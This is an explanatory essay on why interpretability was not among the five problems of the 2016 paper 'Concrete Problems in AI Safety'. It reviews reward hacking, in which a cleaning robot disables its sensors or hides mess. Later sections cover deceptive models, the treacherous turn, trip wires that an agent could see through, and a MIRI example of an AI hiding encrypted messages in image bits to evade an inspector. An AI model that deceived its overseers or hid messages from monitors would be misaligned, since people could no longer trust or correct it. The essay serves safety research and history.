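# Why interpretability was not among the five problems of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

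## The 2016 paper and its five problems

In June 2016, six machine learning researchers released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how AI systems can cause unintended harm. It names five research problems and proposes work on each. Interpretability, research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, especially by examining its insides, is not among them. The paper calls the subject "transparency" and gives it one line in a list of related topics near the end.

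Interpretability's place outside the five problems is strange, given the two lead authors. Chris Olah had already been publishing work on the inner workings of neural networks for more than a year. Dario Amodei later founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others, and his *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the risks of modern AI to nobody being able to see how it works. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, counts interpretability among the things that present-day safety work needs in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). None of the six authors appears to have explained the 2016 choice in print, so any explanation is an inference.

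### The authors

Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new research lab. A note on the title page lists Amodei and Olah as equal contributors, and in OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman describe the paper as led by the Google Brain researchers. Christiano also did some of his work on the paper, though less than half, at OpenAI and as a contractor elsewhere, and by August Amodei had moved to OpenAI too.

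Several of them already had their own concerns about the subject. Amodei had built speech recognition systems at Baidu and Google. In an August 2016 podcast interview (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016), he recalled that a recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers without background noise did very well on similar speech but terribly on accented or noisy speech. Steinhardt and Christiano had both written informally about AI safety in 2015, and the paper credits those writings with inspiring parts of it.

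### Training, objectives and rewards

Programmers create a machine learning system by training a model rather than writing out rules for its behaviour. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and training gradually changes those numbers to improve the outputs. In most of the systems the six authors had in mind, the model is a neural network, built from layers of simple units called artificial neurons.

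The objective function measures how much a system improves. It is the formal quantity that the system is trained to maximise or minimise. In the Conn interview, Amodei gave everyday examples of what this quantity might be: the share of words that a speech recognition system gets wrong, the share of pictures that an image classifier puts in the correct class, or the probability that a system playing the board game Go wins.

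Supervised learning means training a model on inputs paired with correct outputs. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post about image networks, describes the process as showing a network millions of examples and gradually adjusting its parameters until it gives the classifications the engineers want.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, a system that acts in some environment, without giving it the correct answers. The agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward that depends on the result, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward function, the rule that assigns the reward, serves as the objective. Engineers use RL for robots and other autonomous systems, and Amodei mentioned that Google had recently announced it was using RL to control power in its data centres. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes its examples from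 supervised learning and RL, but predicts similar trouble in other kinds of AI.

### What counts as an accident

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of a real-world AI system. In their longer definition, a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system they build and deploy for it produces harmful results that they did not expect. Because an accident requires a gap between what the designer meant and what the system did, a criminal's use of AI to attack someone does not count. Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they set those subjects aside.

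"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by what went wrong in making the system: the designer chose the wrong objective, chose the right objective but could not practically check it often, or chose the right objective but ran into trouble because the system had not learned enough. The five problems fall under these three headings, and the paper illustrates all of them with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

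### A wrong objective

Two of the five problems arise when the formal objective is wrong. More training does not help, because a system that maximised such an objective perfectly, with unlimited data, would still do harm.

*Negative side effects* arise when an objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the world. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path if going straight through is even slightly faster. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many other things a robot could damage, from wall plaster to electrical sockets, to list them all. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that the damage is similar across tasks (knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is cleaning or painting), so it may be possible to address the problem in general.

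"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising change itself as one general remedy. The crudest form penalises the agent for the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. But the agent would then also resist changes it didn't cause, including those made by people. A better form compares the future under the agent's current behaviour with the future in which it had done nothing, so that only its own effects count. Even "nothing" is hard to define, though, because a robot that suddenly stops moving its arms while carrying a heavy box is not being passive.

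The robot that causes side effects still moves the box, but in *reward hacking* the job goes undone because a loophole lets the robot satisfy the objective as written without achieving its purpose. If the robot earns reward for detecting no mess in the office, it can disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. If its designer notices that using more bleach usually goes with a cleaner office, and rewards bleach use, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain.

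Amodei and colleagues argue that these blunders have common causes beyond careless design. A robot can confirm that a room is clean only through imperfect sensors, so its designer has to reward what it perceives rather than what is really there. The bleach case is an instance of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure which tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimises for the measure. Any reward also has to be computed somewhere physical, in a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with. The paper also cites real examples. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. RL agents had also already won video games by exploiting glitches.

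### An objective too costly to check

Sometimes the designer knows what they want, or could at least recognise it on inspection, but inspecting takes too much time or effort to do often. The paper calls this problem *scalable oversight* (its abstract has "scalable supervision"). The true objective for the cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the office. Nobody will do that thousands of times in training, so the robot has to learn from something quicker to check, like whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

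The cleaning robot, for example, should throw out stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray mobile phones. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the building about every object, but, as Amodei remarked in the Conn interview, nobody would sell a robot like that. It has to ask a few times and extrapolate. Some of what it must learn is subtle, such as that a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after. Amodei was fairly optimistic about the cleaning robot itself and called the story a kind of parable. He was concerned about the general case, in which human preferences have many such details and people have little time to explain them.

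"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turns this into a technical problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but is evaluated on all of them. To do well, it has to find proxies that predict the true reward and learn when those proxies are reliable.

Scalable oversight overlaps with the problems of a wrong objective. A stand-in that is easier to evaluate than the real goal is itself slightly wrong, so optimizing it can lead to side effects and reward hacking that a thorough inspection would have caught.

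### Trouble during learning

A correct objective, checked as often as necessary, still leaves the possibility that the system acts on a poor understanding of the world.

*Safe exploration* concerns agents that learn by trial and error. To find better actions, an agent has to try some that do not currently look best, and some of those may be disastrous. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and neither tries to avoid danger. Engineers often add safeguards by hand. They might program a robot helicopter to override what it has learned and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when the dangers are few and known in advance, which they would not be for an agent that runs a power grid. Having a person approve each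 risky action raises the problem of scalable oversight again, because the agent may need to try too many actions too quickly for a person to review. Researchers had arguably studied safe exploration more than any of the other four problems.

*Robustness to distributional shift* concerns systems that meet conditions unlike those of their training. In the paper's notation, a model is trained on data from one distribution, p₀, and then used on data from another, p\*. "Concrete Problems" wants the model to perform well on p\* often and to detect when it is performing badly. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap if it has never encountered one. The paper's greatest concern is silent failure, in which the system is wrong but highly confident, so no one thinks to check.

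Amodei also had in mind a real case, in which Google's photo software labelled photographs of people of colour as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training data made up largely of white faces. He thought the software should have detected that the photographs were unlike its training data and been cautious about assigning any label. The example is a good one, but it also shows that the paper's boundaries are loose, since the same incident is an obvious case for fairness research.

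Distributional shift does not quite fit this heading. The abstract's wording is undesirable behaviour "during the learning process", but the robot in the office has finished training and is already in use. The body of the paper gives a fuller description that fits better, in which the system makes bad decisions because its training data were insufficient or badly chosen, or because the model was not expressive enough.

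### Problems ready for experiment

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" aims to highlight a few safety problems that are "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. It suggests experiments for each of the five. For side effects, it proposes a simulated room in which an agent has to move a block past vases, with a new random layout each time, to test whether the agent can learn to avoid breaking the vases without being told to.

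Much public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Amodei and colleagues say that people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) made the same complaint about most earlier discussion and asked for concerns grounded in real machine learning research.

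Olah and Amodei still accepted that the stakes might grow. Olah called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Amodei went further in the Conn interview. He thought the same faults in an extremely powerful system would lead to the kind of scenario that Bostrom describes. He called his difference with people who work on those scenarios tactical. He wanted problems that a researcher could test on a real system, revise and test again.

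### What Olah was known for

By mid-2016 Olah was known for his pictures and explanations of neural networks. In his January 2015 blog post *Visualizing Representations*, he wrote that his real goal was to understand the internal operations of deep networks. That June, as an intern at Google, he and two co-authors published the *Inceptionism* post, which showed what image networks had learned to detect. He also wrote popular blog tutorials on machine learning. Amodei mentioned both the tutorials and the visualisation work when he introduced Olah, his main co-author, to the podcast's listeners.

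## What the paper says about interpretability

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites two of Olah's publications on the insides of neural networks, both for a single line: "Transparency: How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" The line comes in section 8, after all five problems and just before the conclusion. The word "transparency" appears in only two other places, with a different meaning, and "interpretability" never appears.

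### The entry in section 8

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges other people's work in section 8, "Related Efforts". It mentions engineers who formally verified an aircraft collision avoidance system, the academics and non-profits who study superintelligence, and earlier public calls for research on AI safety. It then lists six related problems, each with one question and some references: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The fairness question, for example, is how to make sure machine learning systems don't discriminate.

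"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats transparency no worse than the other topics on its list. It gives four references for transparency, four for policy, six each for fairness and security, two for privacy and one for abuse. It adds that many such topics are closely related to accidents or overlap with them, and that research on them has "both urgency and great promise", so the line is not a dismissal. But these remarks cover the whole list, and the paper never says how understanding a network would help with problems such as side effects or reward hacking.

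All four transparency references are about visualising what networks have learned. Olah's two are *Visualizing Representations* and *Inceptionism*. The others are *Understanding neural networks through deep visualization* (2015), by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, and *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016), by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, which came out the month before *Concrete Problems*.

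The categories overlap a little. Nguyen and Yosinski had also written *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* with Jeff Clune, about networks that make confident predictions for unrecognisable images. Amodei and colleagues list it under security, but it would have fitted just as well under distributional shift, where their main worry is confident error.

Transparency is also missing from the subjects that the authors set aside in their introduction. This is probably just loose drafting, since abuse is missing too. But it means the authors never say that they are setting interpretability aside, or why.

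### Agents that are easy to read

The two other uses of "transparency" concern an agent's behaviour. Neither involves looking inside a network.

In its discussion of side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a "reward autoencoder", an idea it credits to Greg Wayne. An ordinary autoencoder is a network that learns to turn its input into a code from which it can reconstruct the input. Here the input is the agent's reward function and the code is the agent's actions. Training would push the agent to act so that an observer could infer the reward function from its actions, which the paper calls "goal transparency". The hope is that actions with many side effects are harder to trace to a single goal, so an agent trained this way would tend to avoid them. For example, a robot that carries a box around a vase is plainly moving the box, but if it smashes the vase on the way, an observer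 might wonder which of the two it was rewarded for.

The other use is in the section on scalable oversight, where Amodei and colleagues suggest that semi-supervised reinforcement learning may encourage "communication and transparency by the agent" if the rare evaluations are reliable. Between evaluations, the agent needs easily obtained evidence of how well it is doing, and the user's everyday reaction is a good source. If a robot hides a mess under the rug, the user looks pleased but the true reward is low, so the user's reaction stops being informative. This gives the robot a reason not to hide the mess. The argument depends on reliable evaluations because the robot would benefit from hiding the mess if the evaluator didn't look under the rug either.

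An agent could be transparent in both of these ways even if nobody understood its internal workings. For example, people might guess a robot's goal from its movements without being able to explain how its network computes them. Conversely, a researcher might understand much of the network in a robot that hides messes. The two passages suggest that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats it as important for people to know what an agent is doing, but the paper's approach is to get that knowledge from the agent's behavior.

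A few other passages come close to interpretability without using the word. To help a model detect its own failures under distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" looks to better confidence estimates rather than to examining how the model works. Against reward hacking, it suggests "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal an agent when it exploits them. It also suggests formally verifying parts of a system, though it concedes in section 8 that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

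"Adversarial blinding", another of the paper's suggestions against reward hacking, comes closest to dealing with a network's internals. Engineers train a model so that it cannot use certain information, such as how its reward is generated. This changes what the network represents internally, but the aim is to keep information from the agent rather than to inform the people overseeing it.

### Steinhardt's 2015 essay

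Informal writings by Steinhardt and Christiano inspired parts of the paper. Interpretability was prominent in Steinhardt's, so its absence from the paper's list needs explaining.

Steinhardt (2015), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, asked whether AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, and whether it deserves more. He was then a PhD student, writing mainly for other researchers. His answer to the first question was yes, and he described four flaws in the models that machine learning produces:

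- They are *opaque*. With hundreds of thousands of parameters, it is hard to understand how a model makes its predictions. Practitioners usually looked at which input variables had most influenced each mistake, which took a lot of work even for narrow systems.
- They are *monolithic*. Partly because of their opacity, engineers cannot divide them into self-contained modules.
- They are *fragile*. One classifier that picked out names in text dropped from 92% accuracy to 58% on a dataset that looked much the same.
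- They are *poorly understood*, in the sense that nobody can say when a model will work in a new situation. Steinhardt distinguished this from opacity, which concerns the internal workings of the system as it is now.

He raised opacity again when discussing global catastrophic risks, listing "opaque systems" alongside cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, unemployment and the pursuit of an overly narrow goal. He partly blamed opacity for the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. He thought people might eventually lose the ability to understand or intervene in complex AI systems, and even lose sovereignty if such systems took on executive roles in government or the economy.

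Transparency was also one of five research directions in which he thought researchers could make important progress right away. He argued that it should be relatively easy to ensure that an AI's impact is positive if people can see how it reaches its decisions, and relatively difficult if they can't. He admitted that transparency seemed hard to obtain, especially for AIs that reach decisions through long series of computations.

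His five directions had very different fates in the 2016 paper:

| Steinhardt's research direction | Nearest counterpart in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
|---|---|
| Value learning | No problem of its own, but learning goals from human behaviour appears among the remedies for several problems |
| Weakly supervised learning | Scalable oversight, which includes learning from sparse rewards and noisy hints |
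| Formal specification and verification | A brief suggestion against reward hacking, and a remark in section 8 |
| Transparency | One line in section 8 |
| Strategic assessment and planning | In part, the line on policy in section 8 |

Steinhardt also proposed formal verification and strategic planning, and neither became one of the five problems, so the table alone gives little reason to think that anyone singled interpretability out.

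Of the four engineering flaws Steinhardt lists, only opacity has no clear counterpart among the five problems. Fragility and the difficulty of knowing when a model will work are together more or less what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls distributional shift. The paper's section on that problem also touches on his complaint about monolithic models, since it discusses building systems that keep to a well-defined contract about their behaviour, as good software does. On this point, both Steinhardt and the paper cite work by D. Sculley and colleagues on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning.

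### Christiano's writings on AI control

Christiano commented on a draft of Steinhardt's essay, and Steinhardt cited Christiano's *Advisor games*, also from 2015, as an earlier argument for transparent AI systems. Christiano wrote there that machine learning often produces models people cannot understand, and he called this lack of understanding "an important part of most AI risk scenarios". He argued that if users could understand why a system was making a decision and evaluate the reasoning themselves, it would be much harder for things to go terribly wrong.

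Christiano then tried to define "understandable" precisely. By his definition, people understand why a decision is good if they can tell it apart from a bad one by looking at explanations, without trying both. A vision system would be understandable if it could convince a blind person that its output was correct.

He proposed a game to test for this, with two advisors and a human judge. In a medical version, each advisor argues for a different diagnosis and can point out problems with the other's. One wants the judge to choose well and the other badly, and the judge doesn't know at first which is which. The system passes if the judge chooses well no matter what the hostile advisor does.

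Christiano himself pointed out a serious flaw in the game. The designers can pick an algorithm that works and have the friendly advisor follow it. If the advisors disagree about the algorithm's output, the judge can make them narrow the dispute, step by step, to one elementary computation, then check it. The judge then knows who ran the algorithm faithfully, but not why its answer is right. This strategy depends on trusting the algorithm, which the game was meant to avoid. He suggested several patches, such as barring the judge from knowing anything about the algorithm, but found none of them very satisfactory. He concluded that understandable behaviour would go a long way towards addressing concerns about AI risk, but that nobody had yet stated clearly what it was.

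Christiano's approach is closer to interpretability than the two passing remarks in the 2016 paper, because it aims to let people follow a system's reasoning. But he wanted the system to explain itself under cross-examination, whereas Olah looked at the network directly.

Amodei and colleagues cite Christiano's blog "AI Control" as a whole in their bibliography, and their discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning draws heavily on one of its essays. The index at *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* has 41 titles, on subjects such as approval, mimicry, feedback and goal inference, and none mentions transparency or interpretability. Titles are weak evidence of what the essays cover, though, and the index omits *Advisor games*.

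One post that it does include, Christiano's *Human arguments and AI control*, touches on the subject. Christiano asked whether AI systems far more sophisticated than their users could justify their conclusions to those users. He thought this was hard to study with the systems of the day, which could barely communicate with people, and proposed studying human experts and lay judges instead. He mentioned in passing that researchers could already study the related problems of "understandability and transparency", which seemed important in themselves and which he hoped to discuss soon.

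A year before the paper, one of its authors had recommended interpretability as a research direction for AI safety, and another had called the lack of understanding central to most of the risks. This doesn't establish whether the six of them considered interpretability as a sixth problem and then dropped it. The acknowledgement covers only "parts of" the paper, and neither set of writings was a draft of it.

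### What the authors have said since

No author appears to have explained why interpretability was left off the list. The nearest statements are about what the list was for.

Ignorance of the topic is not a plausible reason for the omission, and Olah is not the only evidence against it. Introducing the August 2016 interview with Amodei, Conn recalled watching the White House's AI symposia that summer, where researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then brought up control, transparency and bias when they described their own work. AI researchers commonly discussed transparency in 2016, often together with fairness, and section 8 also presents the two together.

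In the interview, Amodei said he had started with four or five kinds of failure in mind and found the existing research on them scattered. Like Olah's announcement of the paper, this explains why the five problems were worth studying but not why anything was left out.

In July 2017, when Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI's entire safety team, Wiblin (2017) asked Amodei about the dangers of superhuman AI in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei replied that in "Concrete Problems" he had tried to think conceptually about what can go wrong with systems, rather than about how powerful they are. He gave the example of a wrong objective function, which can cause trouble in both a cleaning robot and a very advanced AI.

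In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei takes much the same view of opacity as Steinhardt and Christiano had ten years earlier. The essay is good evidence of what he believed by 2025, but it can't establish what he thought in 2016. His 2017 remark is more useful for that because it gives a test for what belonged on the list: whether something is a way for a system to go wrong. He did not, however, apply that test to interpretability.

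## The view that the list names failures and interpretability is a tool

One explanation for the omission is that the list names failures, whereas interpretability is a tool. Amodei and colleagues sort their problems by where in the making of a system something went wrong, and nothing has gone wrong merely because a system is opaque. Whether the cleaning robot has caused an accident depends on whether it smashes the vase, not on whether anyone can explain how its network works. Engineers might use interpretability to find out why the robot smashed the vase, so on this view it could have come into the paper only as a remedy, discussed under the problems it helps to diagnose.

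This view fits Amodei's remark in 2017 that he had tried to think about what can go wrong with systems. If it is right, the authors could have left interpretability off their list without doubting that it was useful or feasible, because the list named failures and interpretability is a tool.

### Krishnan's case against a "black box problem"

A later philosophy paper, Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), defends much the same distinction. Krishnan disputes that the "black box problem", users' inability to understand how an algorithm reaches its outputs, is an important problem or even a clear one. The word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, Krishnan argues, so nobody can judge whether a given technical property amounts to it. And people who ask for interpretability often want it for the sake of something else, such as a justification for a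 decision or an assurance that the algorithm doesn't discriminate, which they may be able to get in other ways. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, could compare how often its model refuses similar applicants from different groups, without looking inside the model. Krishnan argues that calling opacity the problem mistakes "one possible solution" for the problem and discourages people from looking for other solutions.

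Krishnan recommends directly discussing the goals interpretability is meant to serve wherever possible. The five problems could be read as an attempt to do that for accidents, since they describe what engineers want to prevent and leave open how to prevent it.

Part of Krishnan's argument works less well for accidents. Andrea Pedeferri (2021), who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains its distinction between causes and justifications. Tracing how a neural network turns an input into an output does not show that the output was justified, just as describing someone's neurons does not explain why they gave an answer in the sense we usually mean. That is a fair complaint from someone an algorithm has turned down for a loan, but an engineer who finds the cleaning robot pouring bleach down the drain wants to know the cause and has little use for a justification.

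Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also disagree with Krishnan about safety. They argue that meeting society's demand for safe AI requires understanding how a trained system functions as a whole, and that the usual methods of explaining AI, which divide the system up, don't provide this understanding. They accept that interpretability is a means to safety and other ends, but think engineers can't do without it.

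Krishnan wrote four years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the argument can show that the distinction is defensible but not that the six authors had it in mind. Krishnan's paper is also milder than its title. As Pedeferri notes, Krishnan says that it makes no decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

### Deception as a missing failure

If interpretability is a tool, whether it belongs in a paper about accidents depends on which accidents the paper covers. It seems most needed for deceptive behaviour, in which a model gives its overseers a false picture of its aims or actions. Most accidents do damage that somebody can eventually see, but a deceptive model's outward behaviour is itself misleading, so observing more of it may not help. Deception is not one of the five problems, so on this view the paper had no heading under which interpretability obviously belonged.

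Amodei makes this argument in his 2025 essay as part of his wider case against opacity. Developers can't predict what harmful actions a model might take, so they struggle to rule them out. They can't systematically block "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, because they can only find them by trial. Opacity also keeps AI out of some work, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation for each decision.

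Amodei pays special attention to deception. He thinks training could unintentionally give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. Developers look for signs of this by interacting with their models, but he compares that to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may tell you something, but you wouldn't rely on it. He wants to be able to catch a model "red-handed" by seeing the deceitful thought itself.

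In a footnote, Amodei suggests that interpretability should serve as a test set for alignment, that is, for whether a model's aims match those its developers intended. In machine learning, a test set is data that researchers keep out of training so they can check what a model has really learned. The methods developers use to make a model behave well would be the training set. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant to train important models directly on the results of interpretability tools, and warns against consulting the tools too often during a single training run, because either would gradually make the check less independent.

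One of Amodei's examples of a training-set method is "scalable supervision", the phrase that the abstract of the 2016 paper uses for scalable oversight. So by 2025 he saw interpretability as different in kind from at least one of the five problems. This only partly supports the tool explanation. An independent check on all the other methods is still a tool, but it would deserve its own section in a safety paper because it wouldn't belong to any single failure.

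Amodei and colleagues also knew about deception in 2016. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which they cite, describes an AI that has found an unwelcome way to achieve its goal but is not yet strong enough to resist the people who would stop it. The AI might "temporarily conceal" the idea until it is strong enough, and then make what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Amodei and colleagues preferred to discuss accidents without extreme scenarios, and the treacherous turn is a fairly extreme scenario.

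"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does include milder deception, as reward hacking. For example, the cleaning robot might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. But none of the five headings covers a system that recognises a test and behaves well to pass it.

### The trip wires

Amodei and colleagues come very close to that case in the last of their ten suggestions against reward hacking. They reason that if an agent is going to try to hack its reward function, its designers should know. The designers could deliberately leave in a few plausible weaknesses that the agent can exploit but wouldn't if its objective were correct. The designers would monitor these "trip wires" and stop the agent at once if it used one. Amodei and colleagues don't expect this to solve reward hacking, but think it might reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis.

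"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns that a sufficiently capable agent could "see through" a trip wire and avoid it on purpose, while still doing harm in less obvious ways.

Amodei made the same point nine years later about the terrorist. If the agent knows which weakness is the trap, the designers learn very little from its good behaviour around it. A natural suggestion would have been to look inside the agent for some sign that it had recognised the trap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't suggest this, and goes on to say that fully solving reward hacking seems very difficult.

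The passage makes it hard to believe that they left out interpretability because they had never thought of deceptive agents. But deception seems to have been marginal to their thinking, since it gets one sentence at the end of a long list. It is reasonable to propose a behavioural test that works on the agents of the day if the agents that could defeat it are a long way off.

### The uses of interpretability credited to Olah

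By 2019 Olah was leading Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described how Olah thought interpretability could make artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) safer. Hubinger wrote the post after a lot of discussion with Olah but warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". The post describes four uses of interpretability, in what Hubinger took to be Olah's order of importance.

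The first is *auditing*, in which developers inspect a system before releasing it to find out what it has learned. If it has learned to pursue some dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they throw it away and try again. Olah's team was practising with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a neural network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The team wanted tools that would find such faults reliably.

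The second use is *deliberate design*. Machine learning researchers mostly made progress by trying many techniques and keeping whatever scored well. If they could see why a model worked, they could design the next one deliberately and would have a better idea of how it might fail. Olah also hoped this would change what researchers found acceptable. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what to worry about in a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done that analysis.

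The third is *feedback on process*. People who train a model could reward it for how it reaches its answers as well as for the answers. Olah and his co-authors had already proposed this in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", and warned that the model might learn to fool whoever was inspecting it. Amodei later advised keeping the test set separate, which is a reason to avoid this use, at least with the most important models.

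Finally, Olah suggested using a network as a *microscope*. Researchers would train a model to make predictions, look inside it to see what it had learned about the world, and use that knowledge themselves, instead of building an agent that acts in the world. Hubinger contrasts Google Translate, which is useful for its output, with an imaginary interface that would show people all the knowledge of language inside Google Translate. Olah thought microscopes posed fewer kinds of accident risk than agents, but he expected them to have trouble competing with agents, so he was mostly counting on the other three uses.

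All of this fits the idea that interpretability is a tool, but it fits poorly with the idea that the tool had to wait until deception became a concern. Hubinger says that auditing could help quite a lot with standard robustness problems as long as the AI is *not* actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. In this account, deception limits the most important use of interpretability, whereas in Amodei's essay it is a main reason for having interpretability at all. The faults that Olah's audits were meant to catch, such as a model learning the wrong stand-in for its goal, closely resemble problems already on the 2016 list.

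### Whether the argument existed in 2016

Olah approved the post as an account of his views in November 2019. Hubinger says that Olah's thoughts on how interpretability could contribute to the safety of advanced AI had not really been recorded before. So Olah may have worked them out after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and in 2016 he may have thought of his research on neural networks mainly as science.

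The microscope has the longest history of the four uses. In his January 2015 blog post on visualising representations, Olah compared looking at a network's internal representations to looking through a telescope. He wrote that you learn something about the telescope, but the remarkable thing is what you learn about the stars. In the passage Hubinger quotes, Olah describes the benefit as a better understanding of data and doesn't mention safety. In the 2019 comments, Olah also said that the microscope idea owed a lot to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

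In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI, had already made a general argument that interpretability helps with safety. Checking a system's outputs on test inputs gives people some confidence in it, and inspecting how it works gives them further ways to verify that it is reliable. The post quotes a researcher on safety-related applications who says that neural networks arouse suspicion even when they are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will perform well on every possible input. It also quotes Fox and Das, who thought that designers should ask whether their systems "work for good reasons" as well as whether they work. MIRI concluded, with some caveats, that to make future AI safer, people could invest disproportionately in transparent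 methods and in ways of making opaque methods more transparent.

According to the acknowledgements, Steinhardt and Christiano gave feedback. Two of the six authors had therefore encountered the argument about three years before their paper, and their writings from 2015 show that they found something like it convincing.

The argument from deception was also in print by the end of 2016. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) proposed eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda. One of them, "informed oversight", is the question of how to train a system so that its overseer can accurately assess what it does. Their example is a system that writes novels and could plagiarise an existing book, rewording it just enough to defeat a text search. A human judge might be much more intelligent than the system and still miss this, because plagiarism is easier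 to commit than to detect.

Their second example is less realistic but shows the difficulty clearly. Suppose one AI system generates pictures of cats, and another has to make sure that the first isn't sending secret messages to a third party. The first system can encrypt a message and put it in the lowest-order bits of the image, the digits that affect its appearance least. Those digits would be random in a picture with no message, and an encrypted message looks random too, so the inspector can't tell whether a picture contains one without the recipient's private key, however clever the inspector is.

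Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from the scalable oversight of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Scalable oversight concerns feedback that takes too many resources to provide, while informed oversight concerns complex and potentially deceptive systems and remains a problem even when feedback is easy to provide. They review research on making machine learning more transparent, including early techniques for visualising neural networks, since these might let an overseer judge a system's internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. They call such research a good first step, but it had not yet dealt with systems capable enough to manipulate or bypass their supervisors.

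This agenda cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so it must have come out later, but its writers and the six authors had exchanged ideas. Taylor and colleagues say that Christiano, one of the six, had discussed informed oversight in detail and that conversations with him inspired some of their topics. Amodei and colleagues thank Taylor for helpful discussions.

The MIRI agenda is probably the best support for the tool explanation. It treats the oversight of potentially deceptive systems as a research problem and lists interpretability under it as a possible aid, not as one of its eight topics. If "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had included a similar problem, it might well have treated interpretability the same way.

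### Scalable oversight is a means too

The distinction between failures and tools doesn't fit the five problems very well. Side effects and reward hacking are failures, but scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness are things engineers would like to have. It is easy to name the failures that safe exploration and robustness are meant to prevent: an agent tries something disastrous, or a model makes a confident mistake in unfamiliar conditions.

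Scalable oversight is harder to fit into this view. Oversight is something people do, and lacking the time for it is no more an accident than lacking the understanding. In his announcement of the paper, Olah illustrates three of the other four problems with harmful or dishonest things a cleaning robot might do, and the fourth with factory habits that may be unsafe in an office. But for scalable oversight, he says an AI system should use human feedback efficiently because asking too often would be annoying.

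Amodei and colleagues connect scalable oversight to harm. If the designer can rarely check the true objective, the system may extrapolate badly from the few samples it gets. But one could describe opacity the same way. If the designer can't see what the system has learned, a system that has learned the wrong thing may pass its tests and go into use. In both cases people lack information they need to correct the system, so it is difficult to see why limited oversight should count as a problem and opacity only as a missing tool.

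"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" even recommends scalable oversight partly because it could help with the other problems. The authors hope that progress on semi-supervised reinforcement learning would help mitigate other safety problems, and they expect it to be useful for reinforcement learning apart from safety. People say similar things about interpretability.

The list covers detecting failures as well as preventing bad behaviour. Under distributional shift, half of what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for is that a model detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. Detecting failures is also the purpose of an audit.

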